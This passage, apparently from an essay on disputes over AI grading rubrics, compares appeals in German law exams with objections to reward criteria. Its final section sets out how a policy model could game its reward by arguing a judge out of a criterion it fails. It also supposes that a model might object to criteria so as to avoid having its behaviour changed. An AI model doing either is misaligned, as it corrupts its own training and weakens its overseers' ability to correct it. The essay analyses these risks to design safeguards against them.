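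Pressure on the author can have the same effect. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2024) reproduces a decision about a trainee lawyer whose criminal law paper had earned 6 points. After the trainee objected, both examiners were willing to give 7. The exam office then wrote to them that they could consider only substantiated objections and asked them to check the increase, and they went back to 6. The courts let the 7 stand. The lower court found that the examiners had returned to 6 only because of the office's mistaken advice, not because they had reconsidered. The Federal Administrative Court added that examiners may reconsider an overall grade even if no single objection succeeds. A rubric author should be equally free to change a criterion after a fair but inconclusive objection, and a developer shouldn't talk the author out of it.

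A developer could guard against its own bias by requiring a named expert to defend the opposite position before anyone marks a criterion as contested. It could also hide the model's results from the reviewers, as BioEVAL did. If it logged each change and the reason for it, as Nagl recommends for exam grading, an outsider could check whether the "contested" label falls mostly on criteria that the model fails. Such a pattern would show the outsider which criteria to examine, but it wouldn't prove bad faith, because models also tend to fail faulty items, as the BioEVAL audit found.

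Ye and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own project, where the coordinating team decides on answer keys and which questions to include. They describe this authority as narrowly concentrated and plan a standing panel from several institutions, with set procedures for disputed questions. The panel would be slower, and its members could share the same blind spots, but none of them would gain from a particular model's score.

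### Should the trained model's objections count?

The policy is graded on each criterion many times during training and may have been trained on literature that the criterion's author hasn't read. Ignoring its objections would mean losing an easy way to find errors. Zhai and colleagues use models in roughly this way. If several strong models all fail a question, experts may look at it again, but agreement among models never settles whether the answer is right.

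Letting an objection change the reward directly is dangerous. Suppose an answer meets every criterion except one worth 5 of 30 points, so it scores 25/30, or 0.83. If it also includes an objection that persuades the judge to drop that criterion for that answer alone, it scores 25/25, or 1.00. Training would reinforce the objection whether or not it was true, and the policy would learn to dispute the criteria in its rubric.

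Applying any rubric change to all the answers in the group removes this incentive. If all eight answers meet the other criteria, they all score 1.00 and every advantage is zero, so training does not reinforce the objection. It is safer still to collect objections outside the graded answers and change the rubric only between training steps, after a human expert has ruled on them.

That may not be enough for a model that understands how its training works, because it might object to criteria that would change a behavior it favors even if it gets no reward for objecting. The reviewer should therefore see the objection and its evidence next to the best case for the criterion, without knowing whether the objection came from the policy, another model or a person. The policy's objection also adds little evidence beyond its original answer. If the policy recommends 5 mg and then objects to a criterion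 that requires 10 mg, the answer and the objection express the same opinion.
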